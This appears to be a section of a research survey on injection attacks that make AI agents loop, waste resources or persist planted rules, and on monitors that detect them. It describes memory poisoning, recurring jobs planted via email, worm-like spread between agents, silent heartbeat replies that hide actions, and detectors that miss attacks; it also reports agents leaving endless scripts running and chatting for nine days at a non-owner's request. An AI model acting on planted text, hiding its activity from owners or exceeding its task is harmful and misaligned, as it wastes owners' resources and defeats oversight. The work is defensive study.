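In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted rules in content that OpenClaw and Claude Code read. A typical rule changed who would receive a reimbursement. They then removed the content and gave the agents a normal task in a new session. When an agent had retained the rule, it followed it in 59% to 76% of cases. Worryingly for monitoring, in 56% of cases the agent followed the rule, completed the task and showed no sign of trouble such as looping or repeated actions without progress.

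Rules meant to disrupt work or waste resources were easier to notice. Agents followed them in only 35% of cases, and 31% of those runs showed anomalies, the highest rate of any goal. The test favoured the attacker, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention. Its main models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also old, but a smaller test on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar results. A planted image on a web page changed that model's later decision in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% for a clean image.

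### Jobs that run without a new request

A scheduled job can run without any later request. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), Maloyan and Namiot use OpenClaw's source code to trace how an attacker could plant one. The attacker sends an email that recommends a daily health check and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email, including the address, in its memory. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a recurring job that contacts the attacker's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner create such jobs, but the owner did ask for this one, so it allows the job. The scheduler then runs the job outside the agent, where no step cap applies. Maloyan and Namiot confirmed that the code permits this route but haven't measured how often a model would follow it.

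A scheduled task can also restore text that someone has removed. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw or Open Door?* describes a demonstration in which researchers got OpenClaw to schedule a task that periodically rewrote the agent's instruction file. Cleaning the file without finding the task would have fixed the problem only until the next rewrite, and the task may be hard to find. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which examines command-line agents, reports that their functions for listing and stopping background work are unreliable. Scheduling is also imperfect, since one task persisted but never ran when the agent was running without an interactive screen.

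OpenClaw can also act unprompted through a feature called a heartbeat. By default, the program runs the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, which may include reading new messages. If nothing needs attention, the agent gives a standard reply that the program hides from the user. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a similar silent option for scheduled jobs in Hermes Agent, another personal assistant. An agent can therefore act on planted text in the background and then report that nothing needs attention, and its owner will see no sign of this outside the logs.

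Content that an agent reads during heartbeats can also enter its memory. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of OpenClaw that ran heartbeats in the same session as the user's conversation. They placed false claims on a copy of a social network for agents. In the worst cases, routine saving moved the claims into long-term memory 91% of the time, and the claims influenced later sessions 76% of the time. The posts contained misinformation but no instructions, so a detector that looks for injected commands would have missed them.

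### Endless work on plain requests

Agents also leave work running when nobody has planted instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports two weeks of tests on six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, where it could store files and run commands. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

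One researcher, who did not own the agents, tried to cause endless loops with four ordinary chat requests:

- **Watch for changed files until nothing changes.** The agent checked for about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
- **Write the time of each check into a file and monitor that file.** The agent started two background scripts with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete.
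- **Compare notes with another agent.** The second agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin. It resolved the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.
- **Reply to each of the other agent's messages with a thought and a question.** The two agents talked for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol together. One of them also created a job that would check for new messages indefinitely.

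The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, under 7,000 a day. That is less than a third of what the hostile OpenClaw skill described earlier added to a single request on Gemini. The loop cost little, but it continued for over a week before an owner intervened.

These failures differ from injection because the person asked openly and the agents hid nothing. The long conversation followed a request with no stopping point from someone who wasn't the agents' owner, and they arguably should have refused it. In the other case, the agent itself chose to use endless scripts. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, the agent correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, then left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Planted text could contain the same requests, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test that here. They chose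 their cases to show that failures exist, not to estimate how common they are.

An endless process is therefore poor evidence of an attack unless the logs show what started it. In an earlier incident, the agents' owner panicked at a seemingly endless exchange and shut one agent down, then learned that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. On their own, the agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue goals. Shapira and colleagues think faulty scheduling may be part of the reason, but even after fixing the setup, they didn't see agents do this without explicit instructions.

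### Work passed to other agents

An agent that delegates subtasks can multiply the total number of turns without any agent exceeding its own cap. Suppose each agent is capped at ten turns and the first agent starts one helper per turn. Together, they can take 10 + 10² = 110 turns. If each of those helpers also starts one helper per turn, the total rises to 10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,110.

Common settings don't always prevent this. A sample in OpenAI's documentation allows at most two helpers to run at once, but that setting doesn't limit how many the agent starts in total. An answer in the LangChain forum thread *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?* gives each helper its own limit of six steps and recommends that the parent also count its helpers.

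Planted text can exploit handovers between agents. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), two agents had to read product reviews before a purchase. A false rule about verification on a hostile website led each agent to delegate to the other. The loop consumed iterations and left one handover without a reply, causing an error that ended the run.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports attack success rates on a test system of six agents. Injection through tool results succeeded 43% of the time, and injection through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that spread through the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work, succeeded 28% of the time, but a single success could affect the whole system.

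Planted instructions can spread between agents that have different owners. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a message could spread by itself between separate OpenClaw agents in a closed network. A trial counted as a success only if the receiving agent saved the planted text in its own instructions, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. One of the three versions of the attack was designed only to use up computing resources, and it succeeded in 62% of its trials.

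The infected agents had up to three attempts at each target, which raised their success rate considerably. On the first attempt alone, it ranged from 22% to 62%. Once saved, the text survived all five restarts in each of 90 further trials. It also spread up to five agents deep, the most the test allowed. Chains were shortest when each agent had to write the text out again, because the instructions became vaguer each time.

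Some agents refused to carry out the planted command but still passed the text on, so blocking the harmful action doesn't stop the spread. OpenClaw's sandbox did stop it completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the sandbox switched on. Spread also depends on how many vulnerable agents each infected agent reaches. At a 40% success rate, that number must average more than 2.5 for the infection to grow.

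Planted instructions can spread between agents through a shared document instead of a chat. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies planted text that persists in one assistant's memory, gets copied into something the assistant produces, and infects an unrelated assistant that reads it. The second assistant's program then receives a normal request from its own user, with all counters at zero.

### Limits that follow the original request

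For helper agents, the remedy is to count all the work against the request that started it. A spending limit on each handover is not enough. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing signed permissions between agents, the limit applies to one permission, and the check doesn't add up what agents have spent. Ten helpers with 50-cent limits could spend five dollars in total and pass every check.

*Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, instead splits the budget, subtracting whatever a helper receives from its parent's share. If the invoice agent starts with 20 calls and gives two helpers eight each, it keeps four. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could enlarge its own budget by giving a helper a negative one.

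*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a rule of this kind holds at any depth. Let an agent have budget B and spend c itself, and let its helpers have budgets B₁, B₂ and so on. The rule is

c + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B.

An agent without helpers uses at most its own budget. If every helper's branch stays within that helper's budget, the parent's branch uses at most c + B₁ + B₂ + …, which is at most B. Repeating this argument up to the first agent shows that the total never exceeds the original budget. Retries draw on the same budget, so they don't break the rule.

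*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that in real systems, two branches may use the same specialist, and a retry may restart a worker under a new identity. A worker can also crash after sending a payment but before reporting it. The paper cites an earlier collection of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

Scheduled jobs need a count that outlives the session. *Bounded Agents* (2026) fixes a budget when a session begins and lets it only shrink as work passes down the chain, which covers helpers but not a job that starts a new session tomorrow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) ties the budget to the owner's credentials, so that helpers share it, and refills it over time. Repeated requests for extra permissions also become more expensive. The cost of a new request is multiplied by

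1 + λ · Σ 2^(−age/T),

where the sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones, λ sets the penalty and T is the time in which it halves. With λ = 0.5 and T = 10 minutes, four requests made just now triple the cost of the next one. An hour later, they add only 3%.

This limits a sudden burst but not a slow loop. A budget that refills by 10,000 tokens a day would have let the nine-day conversation continue indefinitely. A recurring job therefore also needs an expiry date and a limit on the total tokens it can use.

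Instructions saved in memory are harder to limit, because tomorrow's request does come from the owner and should get a new budget. The program would have to add up extra work across sessions and trace it to the note that caused it. Maloyan and Namiot propose labelling every note with its sources and keeping the labels when the agent summarises or rewrites it. With such labels, the program could count the nightly website checks against the supplier's email instead of the owner's request, and stop them once they reached a limit. But a saved rule that sends the totals to a different spreadsheet adds no calls, so no budget would catch it.

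## Signals in the number, cost and repetition of calls

A program that enforces a budget has to count calls and tokens, and the same counts can show that a run has gone wrong. They are the easiest signals to collect, because the program already runs every call and can log how many there were, how long each took and how many tokens the model read and wrote. Planted text might persuade a second language model monitoring the run that all is well, but it can't change how the program counts.

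Each count responds to some attacks and misses others.

| Signal | Rises when | Stays normal when |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per run | The agent keeps rechecking finished work | A tool demands a few very long calls |
| Tokens written per call | A tool demands filler in every request | The agent makes many short calls |
| Total tokens | The agent makes extra calls or longer ones | The agent opens a wrong message instead of the right one |
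| Elapsed time | The agent keeps waiting for a condition | The extra calls are quick |
| Retries | A tool keeps rejecting requests | A tool reports progress instead of errors |
| Calls after the output exists | The agent keeps rechecking finished work | A tool withholds the output |
| Repeated calls | The agent makes the same call and gets the same result | The arguments or results change slightly |

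A monitor needs more than one signal. Counting calls would have revealed little in the simulation that multiplied an agent's output by up to 658. Elapsed time can reveal an agent that is waiting for something. Yu and colleagues also tested their truthful status tool, which they used to keep agents from stopping, on a command-line task that four models normally finished in 22 to 30 seconds. In the attacked runs they selected, the models took between 332 and 1,200 seconds, and a time limit stopped three of the four. A slow server can cause similar delays without an attack.

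### Setting a threshold from ordinary runs

To interpret a count, the owner needs to know what is normal for that kind of task. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a token budget from unattacked runs that finished and passed an independent check. It takes a high quantile of the tokens those runs needed, corrects it using tasks held out of the calculation, and adds a margin.

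Their correction relies on a ranking rule that works for any count. Let n be the number of ordinary runs and α the false alarm rate that the owner will accept. Sort the runs from lowest count to highest and use the count at position

ℓ = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

as the threshold. A later run raises an alarm if its count is higher. If that run comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, its chance of raising a false alarm is at most α. Chen and colleagues don't claim this guarantee for their own budgets, which involve further steps.

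Suppose the invoice agent has run on 100 nights without an attack, handling three invoices each night. It made 5 calls on 91 nights, 6 calls on six nights, 8 calls on two nights, and 13 calls on one night when the mail server was failing. With α = 2%, the position is 101 × 0.98 = 98.98, which rounds up to 99. The 99th-lowest count is 8, so the alarm goes off at nine calls or more.

This threshold would catch a typical termination-poisoning attack, which would raise the count to about 12 or 18 calls. It would miss the planted note that adds three website checks a night, because that brings the total to exactly eight. It would also miss a run in which the agent opens a payroll message instead of the third invoice. And it would flag another night like the one with the failing mail server.

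The threshold of eight calls applies only to nights with three invoices. Each additional invoice adds one call, so a night with eight invoices needs ten calls. The owner should allow up to three calls beyond the number expected for that night's invoices.

Under this rule, a stricter threshold needs more data. The position ℓ can't be larger than n, so a 2% false alarm rate requires at least 49 ordinary runs, a 1% rate requires 99, and a 0.1% rate requires 999. An agent that runs once a night would take seven weeks, over three months and nearly three years, respectively, to collect them. A model upgrade also means collecting new runs, because in *Bounded Autonomy* a budget is valid only for the model and tool set-up that produced it. If some of the "ordinary" runs were attacked, the threshold will be too high.

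### Why open-ended tasks loosen the threshold

The invoice job varies little from night to night, but coding agents vary a lot even when they repeat the same task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared groups of ten runs with the same prompt and code. The most expensive run in a group typically read about 2.5 times as many tokens as the cheapest, and in 72% of groups the ratio was above 2. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the least expensive, and that runs varied more on costlier problems.

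*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured this spread in cost between runs as a geometric standard deviation and found a median of 1.34. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, about two thirds of runs cost between the typical amount divided by 1.34 and that amount multiplied by 1.34. More detailed task descriptions didn't reduce the spread. The paper also cites earlier work in which identical runs differed by up to a factor of 30.

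If costs are lognormal, we can estimate what a cost threshold would catch. For a 2% false alarm rate, the threshold is the typical cost multiplied by the spread raised to the power 2.05. The first row below uses the spread measured across repeats of one task. The other two use larger, invented spreads, which might arise if a monitor used one baseline for many different tasks.

| Spread of ordinary runs | Threshold, as a multiple of typical cost | Caught if the attack doubles the cost | Caught if it multiplies the cost by 4 | Caught if it multiplies the cost by 10 |
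|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.8 | 62% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 3 | 9.5 | 8% | 21% | 52% |

An owner's request to "check our suppliers' invoices for anything unusual" is probably closer to the lower rows, because some nights there is nothing to find and on others the agent has good reason to read a dozen old contracts.

A monitor could instead predict each run's cost and update the prediction as the run proceeds. *TokenCast* (2026) makes such forecasts at four points in a run. It also measured costs on 48 tasks from four benchmarks, with at least eight runs of each, and again found wide variation. Its forecast ranges were wider than the model's forecasts of its own cost, but scored better because they missed the true cost by less. Because these forecasts depend on the run so far, an attack that starts early could raise the forecast along with the cost,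 so that the run appears to be on track.

### Calls made after the output exists

Comparing a run's length with the normal length is a poor way to detect injection when the task is long. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an agent running Nemotron-3-Super went from 2 calls to 16 on an office task, eight times as many. In another, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B also made 14 extra calls, but it went from 30 to 44. That 47% increase is within the ordinary variation of many long tasks.

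A program can avoid this problem by counting only the calls made after the work is finished. In the workplace-chat test, a limit of five such calls would have distinguished a normal run, which made one status check, from the run that made 36 because updates never stopped. The same limit could also work for a task that needs 30 calls.

The program needs an outside check to detect when the work is finished, like the one for three matching spreadsheet rows. Yu and colleagues' tasks had such checks, and every attacked run passed them. Once the invoice check passes, an ordinary run makes no more calls, or perhaps one to reread the spreadsheet.

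The signal doesn't work against a hostile tool that withholds a total, and an open-ended task has no clear point at which to start counting. The check may also cover less than the user requested. In the chat test, the user had asked the agent to confirm that the directory was up to date, so the agent was following instructions when it kept looking.

### Repeated calls in ordinary runs

An agent that makes no progress often does the same thing again. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a repeat as a step in which the agent makes a call it has already made in that run, with the same arguments, and gets the same result. Write aₜ for the call at step t, oₜ for its result, and κ for a function that puts calls in a standard form, so that spacing and the order of arguments don't matter. Step t is a repeat if, for some earlier step i,

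κ(aₜ) = κ(aᵢ) and oₜ = oᵢ.

A step counts as a repeat only if its result exactly matches that of an earlier step, but other steps can come between them. In one run, an agent counting groups of online servers on a grid searched for the next unvisited server three times. It got the same coordinates each time because it hadn't marked that server as visited, so the second and third searches were repeats.

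Agents often repeat calls even without an attacker. The *DeLoop* experiments used Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns coding problems into sequences of tool calls. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured repeats by Jev, a fast decision model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. It used a stricter definition, counting an action as a repeat only from the third time the agent took it in the same observed state.

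| Agent and tasks | Repeats start at | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CodeGym, full history in context | the second time | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, CodeGym, older history summarised | the second time | about 25% |
| Jev, household tasks | the third time | 28% |
| Jev, cooking game | the third time | 68% |
| Jev, finding and fetching with a map | the third time | 84% |

Jev's figures are high partly because a run that got stuck kept repeating steps until it reached the limit of 100 actions. They don't indicate what to expect from an agent built on a full language model.

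The two CodeGym rows are more useful for monitoring. On long jobs, the program often replaces older parts of the context with a summary, and the agent then loses track of what it has done. Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting the record of the agent's latest call at 300 points. The agent repeated the call 49% of the time without the record and 3% of the time with it. Newer models have the same problem. On tasks long enough to need a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated itself in 33% of runs with the full history and 62% with summaries. In these experiments, though, the program summarised the context after a few thousand tokens or less, much earlier than it would in most deployed agents.

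The share of repeats also rises as a run goes on. With summaries, 4% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps were repeats, compared with 43% of steps 16 to 20. With the full history, the share rose from 2% to 14%. A monitor should therefore compare a run with others of similar length that handle history the same way. An attack that lengthens a run may also cause repeats indirectly, by filling the context until the program has to summarise it.

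Repeated calls are better evidence that an agent is stuck than that someone has attacked it. On the map tasks, Jev failed in 61 of the 64 runs with repeats and succeeded in all 36 without them, but on the household tasks it succeeded in 14 of 44 runs with repeats.

Blocking repeated calls alone does little to help a language-model agent. In one *DeLoop* test, a program refused any repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed calls it had already made in 71% of tasks, about as often as before, and used slightly more tokens. A log of only executed calls would make the loop appear to have ended while the owner was still paying for it, so a monitor should count refused calls too. Jev's success on the map tasks rose from 39% to 62% when the program only blocked repeats, and to at least 97% when a language model took over for two actions after each detected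 loop.

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeats by pairing each repeated action with the agent's next non-repeating one. This reduced repeats from 25% of steps to 2.5%, with similar task success. A repeat from this agent would be rarer and so more informative, but they didn't test the agent under attack.

### What exact matching misses

An attack can keep an agent calling tools without causing an exact repeat. The hostile tools in the 658-fold simulation required a stage number that increased with each call, so the arguments were always different. Yu and colleagues' status tool returned the number of updates still pending, which could change between identical requests. Under the *DeLoop* definition, a check that returns a new number is not a repeat, even if the agent has made the same request 30 times.

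Ordinary runs contain many near-repeats, so a looser definition of repetition would also flag many of those. Chen and colleagues counted several kinds of near-repeat in the same CodeGym runs. The last column compares the odds of failure in runs with each pattern with the odds in runs without it, when the agent had its full history.

| Pattern | Share of calls, full history | Share of calls, summarised | Odds of failure |
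|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result | 6.6% | 24.8% | 1.62 times |
| Same tool, with a small change in arguments or an identical result | 46.7% | 34.3% | 0.68 times |
| Same call, different result | 8.9% | 10.7% | 2.00 times |
| Different call, result already in context | 21.1% | 22.5% | 0.69 times |

Calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments make up almost half of ordinary calls and are more common in successful runs, so a rule that flagged them would flag normal work. The invoice agent, for example, makes such calls when it opens three messages in turn.

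A monitor that counts repeated calls but ignores their results can mistake normal work for an attack. For example, a coding agent has good reason to rerun the same tests after editing a file. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that expensive coding runs that were not under attack often involve repeatedly viewing and editing the same file.

The more times in a row an agent repeats a call, the stronger the evidence that something is wrong. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, treats itself as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents sometimes retry a broken tool several times, so a shorter limit would raise more false alarms. But counting identical repeats misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls, or one that repeats a call whose result contains a new number each time.

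*Bounded Autonomy* also checks for progress from outside the agent. Over a moving window of recent calls, its program compares the arguments, the results and any verified change in the data the task is meant to alter. If a hostile tool falsely reports that a stage is complete, the check will still find no new row in the spreadsheet. The window has to be longer than the longest series of calls the agent normally makes while only reading. The invoice agent makes four calls before it writes anything, so an alarm after three calls without a change would go off every night.

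### Text filters, self-checks and safety judges

More elaborate detectors don't necessarily do better than counts. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported the simulation with the 658-fold increase, tested several detectors on its attacked runs.

The first was a perplexity filter, which measures how unusual a text looks to a language model and can catch attacks that use garbled or unnatural wording. The researchers scored the user's query and the first tool result in each run, kept the higher score, and set the threshold at the highest score of any legitimate tool description. The thresholds were between 39 and 94, depending on the scoring model. The attacked runs scored between 11 and 15 on average because the hostile text was ordinary prose about a procedure, so the filter did not flag them.

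Zhou and colleagues then asked the agent's own model whether it should abort because of suspicious behaviour. They also gave the complete record of each run to two models trained to recognise unsafe content, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each of the three checks flagged under 3% of the attacked runs. All three could raise an alarm, since they often flagged a competing attack that distracts the model with unrelated puzzles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the self-check failed because the long calls looked like a required part of the task. The other two models missed the attack because they were looking for unsafe content, and a long list of filler isn't unsafe.

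A judge told to look for waste might have done better, but asking a similar question about deliberate malfunction detected few of Zhang and colleagues' instructions to repeat an action.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether comparing an agent's output length with its normal length would detect the attack, but their data suggest that it would. Across all the models and benchmarks, the shortest average output under attack was about 44 times as long as the longest normal average, though individual runs may have overlapped. The tasks were short and needed only one tool, which makes a baseline easy to set. The researchers also recommend defences based on agents' normal behaviour.

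In the same study, fixed limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the maximum cost, but the attack still succeeded at a high rate against most models by using up much of what the limits allowed. Reaching a limit isn't good evidence of an attack, since a hard task or a broken tool can also cause it.

### When a cap does not cover the loop

A cap may not limit the cost if the developer puts it in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent's source code for loops that nothing reliably ends. It maps the paths that can lead from an action back to itself, including those a framework creates when it passes results to tools or hands work to another agent. It then selects the loops that can call models, call tools or grow the context, and checks whether a limit applies to each loop as a whole.

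In July 2026, the researchers reported using IAL-Scan to check 6,549 public agent projects. It flagged 74 loops, and a manual review confirmed that 68 of them, in 47 projects (0.7%), were unbounded. The true number is probably higher, because the scan covered only Python code built on eight frameworks and missed seven loops that a check of other detectors' reports turned up. The researchers counted flaws in code and did not measure how many runs actually went on forever.

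The frameworks involved generally offer caps, but these didn't cover the loops for several reasons:

- **The cap is on an inner loop.** A limit of ten turns applies to one run of the agent, but the surrounding code can start the agent again.
- **The exit depends on the model.** The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing forces it to stop.
- **Retries have no limit.** When the model's output is invalid or a tool fails, the code tries again. This was the most common pattern, with 17 of the 68 cases.

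In one case, a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template had no limit on retries after an empty answer. Each time the model returned one, the code added a message asking for a real answer and called the model again, which made the context longer.

The same mistake would be easy to make with the invoice agent. Suppose a script restarts the agent until the spreadsheet has three correct rows, and each run is capped at ten turns. If a planted email leads the agent to enter a wrong total every time, the script will restart it all night. Each run makes only five calls and looks normal, so the monitor has to add up calls across restarts to detect the attack.

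*Bounded Autonomy* prevents such resets by giving each part of a task a single budget that restarts and retries can't renew. Before every model call, the program sets aside the most the call could use, which is its input plus the longest output allowed. If the budget can't cover that amount, the call doesn't run. After each call, the program returns the unused part to the budget. The total can't exceed the budget, even if the last call is long. A separate, fixed reserve covers recovery from failures, with a limited number of attempts for the whole run. This works only if every call goes through the program and the developer has divided the task into parts with a test for each. Dividing a task this way is much easier for invoices than for open-ended research.

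### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs, of which 10 are attacked. A detector catches 90% of attacked runs and has a false alarm rate of 2%. It raises 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones (2% of the other 9,990 runs), so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

In general, if p is the share of runs that are attacked, d the share of attacked runs that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

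pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

| Attacked runs in 10,000 | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.9 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A stricter threshold rarely catches as many attacks, which the last row does not account for. With the spread of 1.34 measured for repeated coding tasks, lowering the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% raises the threshold from 1.8 to 2.5 times the typical cost. The detector would then catch 24% of attacks that double the cost, down from 62%. The ranking rule would also need 999 ordinary runs. A company could collect them faster by pooling runs from different agents, but that widens the spread and raises the threshold again.

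Requiring two signals to agree can reduce false alarms. If two detectors each had these rates and made independent errors, both would flag 8.1 of the attacked runs and only 4 of the others, so 67% of the alarms would be real. In practice, their errors tend to coincide. For example, when the mail server fails, the invoice agent retries more, uses more tokens and takes longer on the same night.

With these numbers, if the program ended every flagged run, it would stop about 22 legitimate runs for each attacked one. It could instead pause the run before its next write or outgoing message, or pass the record to a slower and more expensive check. That check would examine 209 runs instead of 10,000, and about one in 23 would have been attacked, compared with one in 1,000 of all runs.

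## Signals in which tools are called and whether they fit the task

Checking only flagged runs leaves enough resources to examine what the agent did as well as how much it did. If an agent processing invoices opens a payroll message instead of the third invoice, the number of actions stays the same, but the log records which message it opened.

### Warning signs in single calls

Five signs are worth looking for in a log, although each can also appear in a run that nobody has attacked.

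| Sign | Example in an attacked invoice run | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A tool the agent has never used for this kind of task | It searches the company's contacts | The task has an unusual detail that night |
| A sensitive call soon after an untrusted read | It sends a message after opening an email | It writes to the spreadsheet after opening an email |
| An argument copied from untrusted text | The recipient's address comes from an email | The invoice total comes from an email |
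| A call absent from a plan made before the agent read anything | It sends a message | A supplier has moved its invoice to a website |
| A call that serves no part of the request | It opens a payroll message | It opens the wrong message by mistake |

A list of the tools used in earlier runs is enough to spot a new one, but a list built from a short history can omit tools the job rarely needs. If the job needs a certain tool on one night in 100, the chance of not seeing it in 100 nights is 0.99^100, or 37%.

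The invoice agent always writes to the spreadsheet after reading emails, so an alarm for any sensitive call made after reading untrusted text would go off every night. An alarm for any argument copied from an email would also go off every night, because the totals have to come from the emails. The monitor's rules need to specify which arguments may come from outside text.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) has a planning model declare the allowed source of each security-critical argument: the exact words of the user's request, a value copied unchanged from a tool result, or a value the agent worked out from a tool result. For values from tool results, the model also lists the tools that may supply them. In the invoice job, the totals could come from the tool that opens messages, but the spreadsheet's name would have to appear in the owner's request, so a name taken from an email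 would raise an alarm.

### A learned model of the whole run

Instead of writing rules for each sign, developers can train a model on many labelled runs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, built a small model that reads the log of a finished run, without access to the agent's own model. It works in four steps:

1. **Collect the log.** For each step, DriftNet takes the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result. It also needs a list of the user's contacts and their email addresses.
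2. **Turn each step into numbers.** An existing text model converts the step's text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A program adds four more, which indicate whether the call's arguments include email addresses or web addresses from outside the user's known world.
3. **Compare the steps.** A transformer, the type of network behind language models, relates every step to those before and after it.
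4. **Produce two outputs.** One is the probability that an injection compromised the run. The other labels each step as benign, the injection point, hijacked, or a failed injection that the agent resisted.

In one training run, an agent looks up a loan's fees, and the result includes a false policy about sending details to an outside address for verification. The four added numbers are all zero at this step because the agent itself has done nothing unusual. In the next step, the agent registers the outside address as a beneficiary, and three of the four numbers become positive. DriftNet learns to connect the poisoned result with the action that follows.

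The data came from AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain's earlier collection of 12,536 simulated runs covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. They tested DriftNet on 1,722 runs whose tasks did not appear in training, and compared it with a simple statistical model that used six features, including the number of steps, outside recipients and suspicious keywords.

| Type of run | Test runs | Flagged by DriftNet | Flagged by the simple model |
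|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed from the injection onwards | 450 | 99.8% | 90.2% |
| Agent obeyed for one or two steps, then recovered | 208 | 98.6% | 11.1% |
| Agent obeyed after a delay | 117 | 93.2% | 17.1% |
| Agent resisted the injection | 218 | 0% | 17.0% |
| No attack, but suspicious-looking content | 204 | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| No attack | 525 | 1.5% | 9.0% |

Overall, DriftNet caught 98.5% of the compromised runs, and 98.2% of its alarms were real, which gives an F1 score (a combined measure of the two) of 0.983. But 45% of the test runs were compromised. If one run in 1,000 were compromised and the error rates stayed the same, only about 6% of the alarms would be real.

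DriftNet also labeled the steps accurately, identifying the exact injection point in 98.7% of the compromised runs. From these labels, the invoice agent's owner would know which email to remove and which later actions to undo. DriftNet can't stop an outgoing message, though, because Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested it only on finished runs.

DriftNet missed 12 compromised runs. In 11 of them, the hijacked actions stayed inside the user's own systems, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder, so the numbers about outside addresses did not reveal the attack. Opening a payroll message would look much the same in those numbers. Problems in the data also contributed to the misses, since in nine of the 12 runs the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction. A different threshold would change little, because most of the missed attacks and false alarms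 had probabilities close to 0 and 1 respectively.

It is unclear how well these results would carry over to other agents, because Llama 3.3 70B generated every run and Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not test DriftNet on runs from other models or on real logs. The data also unintentionally links a run's type to its setting. Runs set in the same fictional world, with the same people and companies, tend to be of the same type, so a program given only a run's world can tell compromised runs from others with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common type. DriftNet receives those names as part of each step's text. This pattern can't explain how DriftNet finds the right step within a run, but it may have raised the whole-run scores.

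### Comparing each call with the request

A second design uses a language model to check whether a proposed tool call fits the user's request before the call runs. The model's input sometimes also includes the agent's reasoning or earlier results. This design needs no labelled runs from the monitored agent.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, developed an early version. Their program first extracts the user's instructions from the request. It then extracts each instruction that appears in the agent's plans, tool calls and tool results, and a language model scores how much that instruction contributes to each of the user's instructions, from 0 to 1. If c(e, t) is the contribution of instruction e to user instruction t, the total score is

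C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + …

The program flags the instruction only if the total is zero. It blocks a flagged call and reminds the agent of the user's goals so the agent can try again.

The threshold is this lenient because legitimate tasks need preparatory calls. If a user asks for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free deserves a high score even though it doesn't book one. The leniency also lets through needless calls that have some connection with the task. For example, reopening an invoice to check its total would score above zero no matter how many times the agent had already done it.

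On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent completed 69.8% of its tasks under attack, up from 50.1%, and 73.2% without an attack, up from 69.1%. So the check did not hinder ordinary work on this benchmark, although task completion measures false alarms only indirectly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the check might be able to deceive the scoring model.

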